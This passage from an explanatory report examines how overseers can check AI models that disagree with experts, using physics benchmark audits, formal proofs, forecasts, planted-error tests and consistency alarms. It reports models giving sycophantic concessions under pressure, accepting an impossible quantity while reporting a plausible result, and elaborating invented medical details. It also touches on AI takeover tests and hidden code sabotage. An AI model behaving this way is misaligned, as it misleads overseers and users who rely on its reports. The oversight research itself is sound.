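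Models also contradicted the specialists and were wrong. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a relevant paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, unchanged, to a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used a paper's starting data in place of the data given in the question. A reviewer who checked only that the model had cited a real and relevant paper could easily miss these last two mistakes.

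Taking away web access barely changed the models' average accuracy, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. If so, a model and a physicist who both rely on a wrong published formula would probably make the same mistake, even if the model looked nothing up.

A larger audit suggests that an overseer should check the answer key when a strong model keeps failing the same question. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine widely used physics tests. On four of the tests, they reviewed all 250 questions on which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The physicists put the blame as follows:

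| Cause | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38% |
| Model was wrong | 12 | 5% |

In one case, the model's answer for the tension in a rope was P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Many of the 143 faulty questions were ambiguous, so the model was not necessarily right on them. For example, one question on another test did not specify a convention for measuring spin, and the two usual conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

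The 5% figure comes from questions that a strong model failed every time, so it does not apply to disputes in general. GPT-5.6 Sol still got about 21% of its attempts wrong on the 116 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that passed the physicists' review. Repeating a question doesn't always expose such errors. In one problem, all four attempts found the correct three numbers but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, all four wrongly assumed that the pieces of an exploding projectile land at the same moment.

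An overseer may have more reason to believe a model that disputes the experts' arithmetic than one that rejects their concepts. *PHYRD* (2026), another test based on physics research, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75.

### Should a model defer to the consensus?

A developer has to decide what a model should tell people when its estimate differs from specialists' estimates. The model could defer to the consensus by default, or follow the evidence and state how confident it is.

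Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, that Claude's confidence should match the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". A model that contradicts an official body may still agree with the scientific consensus, because the body's position can lag behind that consensus or simplify it.

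OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, put more emphasis on presenting the views of others. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that under the principle "Seek the truth together", models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". On scientific questions, a model following this aim would usually report what journals and expert bodies conclude, which is close to deferring to them. The aim gives little guidance for cases in which the reliable sources are wrong.

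The best argument for deferring to the experts is that a settled consensus is usually more accurate than the model, and that the model's mistakes spread further than a person's. If the consensus is right 98% of the time and the model 95%, the model is wrong in 72% of their disagreements. A doctor who wrongly rejects the consensus misleads their own patients, while a model may give the same wrong advice to everyone who asks. Askell and Carlsmith also worry about this wide influence, and want Claude to avoid making people's views more alike.

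The best argument for following the evidence is that a model that always defers to experts can never reveal their mistakes. A deferential model in 1970 would have attributed every ulcer to excess acid. In the opening example, deferring would also lower the model's accuracy from 95% to 87%. Similarly, Ansari and colleagues note that rewarding agreement with a flawed answer key during training can penalise correct reasoning.

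For oversight, it seems best to ask the model for both the experts' view and its own. It could report that most specialists consider drug X safe for patients over seventy, and that it sees a 30% chance they are wrong. The overseer can keep following the specialists while recording the model's estimates. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to express disagreement openly, but not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

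A model's stated probability is useful only if the model is well calibrated. To check this, an overseer needs questions whose answers do not depend on the disputed opinions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can settle nearly all of a dispute. A formal proof contains every step, written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's reputation and eloquence make no difference.

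On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a referee to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Chandra and colleagues also cite AI proofs from 2026 on fluid flow and on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks, both available in formal versions.

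People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" accidentally included all odd numbers, the proof would take one line, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number. The program would accept that proof because the reasoning follows validly from the faulty definition. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to confirm that the formal statement concerns the usual zeta function and covers all the zeros in question, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

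Checking the definitions is far less work than checking the whole proof, and several people can do it separately. If three mathematicians each have a 5% chance of missing a faulty definition, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in 8,000 cases. The risk is lower still if mathematicians have already used the same definitions in many other proofs.

Formal proof is much less useful for claims about the physical world. A proof could show that drug X lowers blood pressure in a mathematical model of the circulation, but not that real patients resemble the model. Similarly, a proof that a training method produces safe AI systems would hold only for systems that satisfy its assumptions.

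### Experiments and forecasts

An experiment can settle a dispute about the world if the two positions imply different results. Suppose a model predicts that drug X lowers blood pressure, the experts predict that it doesn't, and the model has a 74% chance of being right. A trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effect if there is one and a 5% chance of a false positive if there isn't. A positive result would raise the probability that the model is right to 98%, and a negative one would lower it to 23%.

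Before a trial, the two sides should agree on what would count as a positive result. Otherwise, the loser can blame the trial's design. Trials of antibiotics settled the ulcer dispute, but a single experiment can mislead, and many findings fail to replicate. Experiments can also be slow, expensive or too dangerous to run, such as giving an AI system a real chance to seize control of a data centre to see whether it would.

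Forecasts are an easier test when events will settle the question anyway. The model and the experts each state probabilities in advance, and the overseer scores them once the outcomes are known. The outcomes can show that a model has only learned to imitate experts, as real replications did for SCORE's automated systems.

An overseer comparing a model with experts learns most from the questions on which they disagree. If the model is 95% accurate, the experts are 87% accurate, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about a sixth of questions, and the model is right in 74% of those disputes. Resolving 35 disputes would then give the overseer about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and finding that many disputes would take about 210 questions.

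Accuracy on easy, short-term forecasts may be weak evidence of accuracy on hard, long-term ones. The outcomes must also be unknown when the model answers, or the model may recall them. Even the unpublished physics problems were not completely safe, because one of the solutions appeared in print after the tests.

### Errors planted in sound work

An overseer can also create questions with known answers by changing one fact in a piece of sound work and seeing who notices. Lavinda, a chemist, tried this with the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026. The sound version described how a student made adipic acid from cyclohexene with a yield of about 55.5%. Five altered versions each contained an error, such as a melting point 18 degrees too low or 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres.

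Lavinda first asked the model for a routine evaluation, then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked it to look for errors line by line. The model noticed three of the five errors in the first round and all five in each of the other two.

The two missed errors show why an overseer should not treat a model's approval as a sign that work is sound. In the version with 2.75 litres, the model accepted the impossible quantity, inferred that another ingredient must have limited the reaction and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When prompted to look again, it identified the wrong unit but did not correct the yield. An overseer should therefore give separate scores for finding an error and for correcting it.

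The unaltered version, which had no errors, served as a control for false alarms. After hearing about the teaching assistant, the model opened all six replies by conceding that the assistant might be right, including the one about the unaltered version. In that reply it kept the correct yield but raised some speculative doubts. A model that changes its position under pressure has not necessarily found a mistake.

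This was a small pilot, with one run per version and one person, Lavinda, judging the replies. With three detections out of five, the true rate could be from about 15% to 95%. Some altered versions also changed more than one detail. A much larger study by Omar and colleagues, which Lavinda summarises, planted one invented detail in each of a set of medical cases. Under ordinary instructions, six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 83% of their answers.

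An overseer could give the model and the experts the same work with planted errors to see which is better at finding them. But whoever plants the errors has to know that the original work was sound, so this method cannot test for a mistake that the whole field makes.

### Experts who rule answers out

A specialist who doesn't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without being able to say what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such knowledge to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer.

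Each option on a question belongs to a different specialty. The overseer picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says no, the overseer checks whether the model chose the rejected option. A model that is wrong on a four-option question has chosen one of three wrong options, and the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them. Each time the model is caught choosing a rejected option therefore stands for about three errors. With K options, an equivalent form of their formula is

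estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)h

where h is the share of these questions on which the model chose the rejected option. If K is 4 and h is 5%, the model's estimated accuracy is 85%.

Such answers carry less information than full answers. If the model is 85% accurate, an overseer needs about 3.4 times as many of them to estimate its accuracy equally precisely on questions with four options, and about 10.4 times as many on questions with ten. Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on medical and financial questions without a complete answer key. They also used the estimates to guide the automatic design of AI agents, and the agents' performance improved.

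The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If 2% of their rejections exclude the right answer on four-option questions, a perfect model would appear only 94% accurate. The method also estimates average accuracy, so it may not settle a particular dispute. If a model contradicts cardiologists about a heart disease, another cardiologist may just make the same mistake as the first ones.

### Contradictions between judges

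The rate at which a model and an expert disagree limits how accurate they can both be, even when nobody knows the right answers. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of questions, they cannot both be right 90% of the time.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this idea into an alarm in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. The overseer chooses a minimum accuracy for each type of question, and a program checks whether every judge could meet those minimums under any possible answer key. If no such key exists, at least one judge must be below a minimum.

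In an example with 25 pairs of chatbot answers, two judges decided whether A was better, B was better or the two were tied. One judge, a vote among the test's creators, chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other, GPT-4, chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel puts the highest accuracy that both judges could reach on all three types of pair at about 46%, but the counts allow two-thirds, for instance if A was better in 6 pairs, B was better in 15 and the other 4 were ties. Both figures are below 70%, so the alarm would sound if the overseer required that level of accuracy.

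The alarm needs no expert opinion, but it does not identify which judge is at fault. If the judges agree completely, it can rule nothing out, since they could all be right or all wrong. Unsupervised elicitation has the same limitation, since it can mistake a consistent falsehood for the truth.

### Why fuzzy tasks escape most of these checks

All these checks are harder to use on fuzzy tasks, which make up much of alignment research. One example is judging how well the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger system.

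| Check | What it needs | The difficulty in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise statement | "A good guide" has no agreed definition |
| Experiment | A result that settles the question | The larger system may not exist yet, or may be too dangerous to test |
| Forecast | A deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome | A hidden failure may appear too late, or never |
| Planted errors | Work that is known to be sound | Experts may not agree on which assessments are sound |
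| Ruling out answers | A list of options that match specialties | The answer is a matter of degree, and no specialty covers it |
| Consistency test | A limited set of verdicts | Judges can share a mistake, and there may be no single right verdict |

The consistency test is the easiest to adapt, because people often judge fuzzy work by choosing between two options. When the AI safety researchers first compared research proposals, they disagreed on 47% of pairs. If one proposal in each pair really was better, two typical researchers' error rates add up to at least 47%, so at least one of them was wrong on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The test cannot show which researcher that was, or which proposals were better.

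Physics has the same division between checkable and fuzzy work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question worth asking and turned it into a solvable problem. In their experience, AI agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, though they have not measured this. Ansari and colleagues gave open problems in physics to agents similar to those that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents made much less progress and fully solved none of the problems.

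An overseer can compare the model with the experts on the parts of a fuzzy task that have checkable answers. The model and the researchers can each forecast the result of an alignment experiment before it is run, or look for sabotage that has been deliberately hidden in sound code. But a model that is good at finding sabotage may be poor at judging whether a safety argument applies to a new system, so its record on the checkable parts is only indirect evidence of how well it judges the rest.
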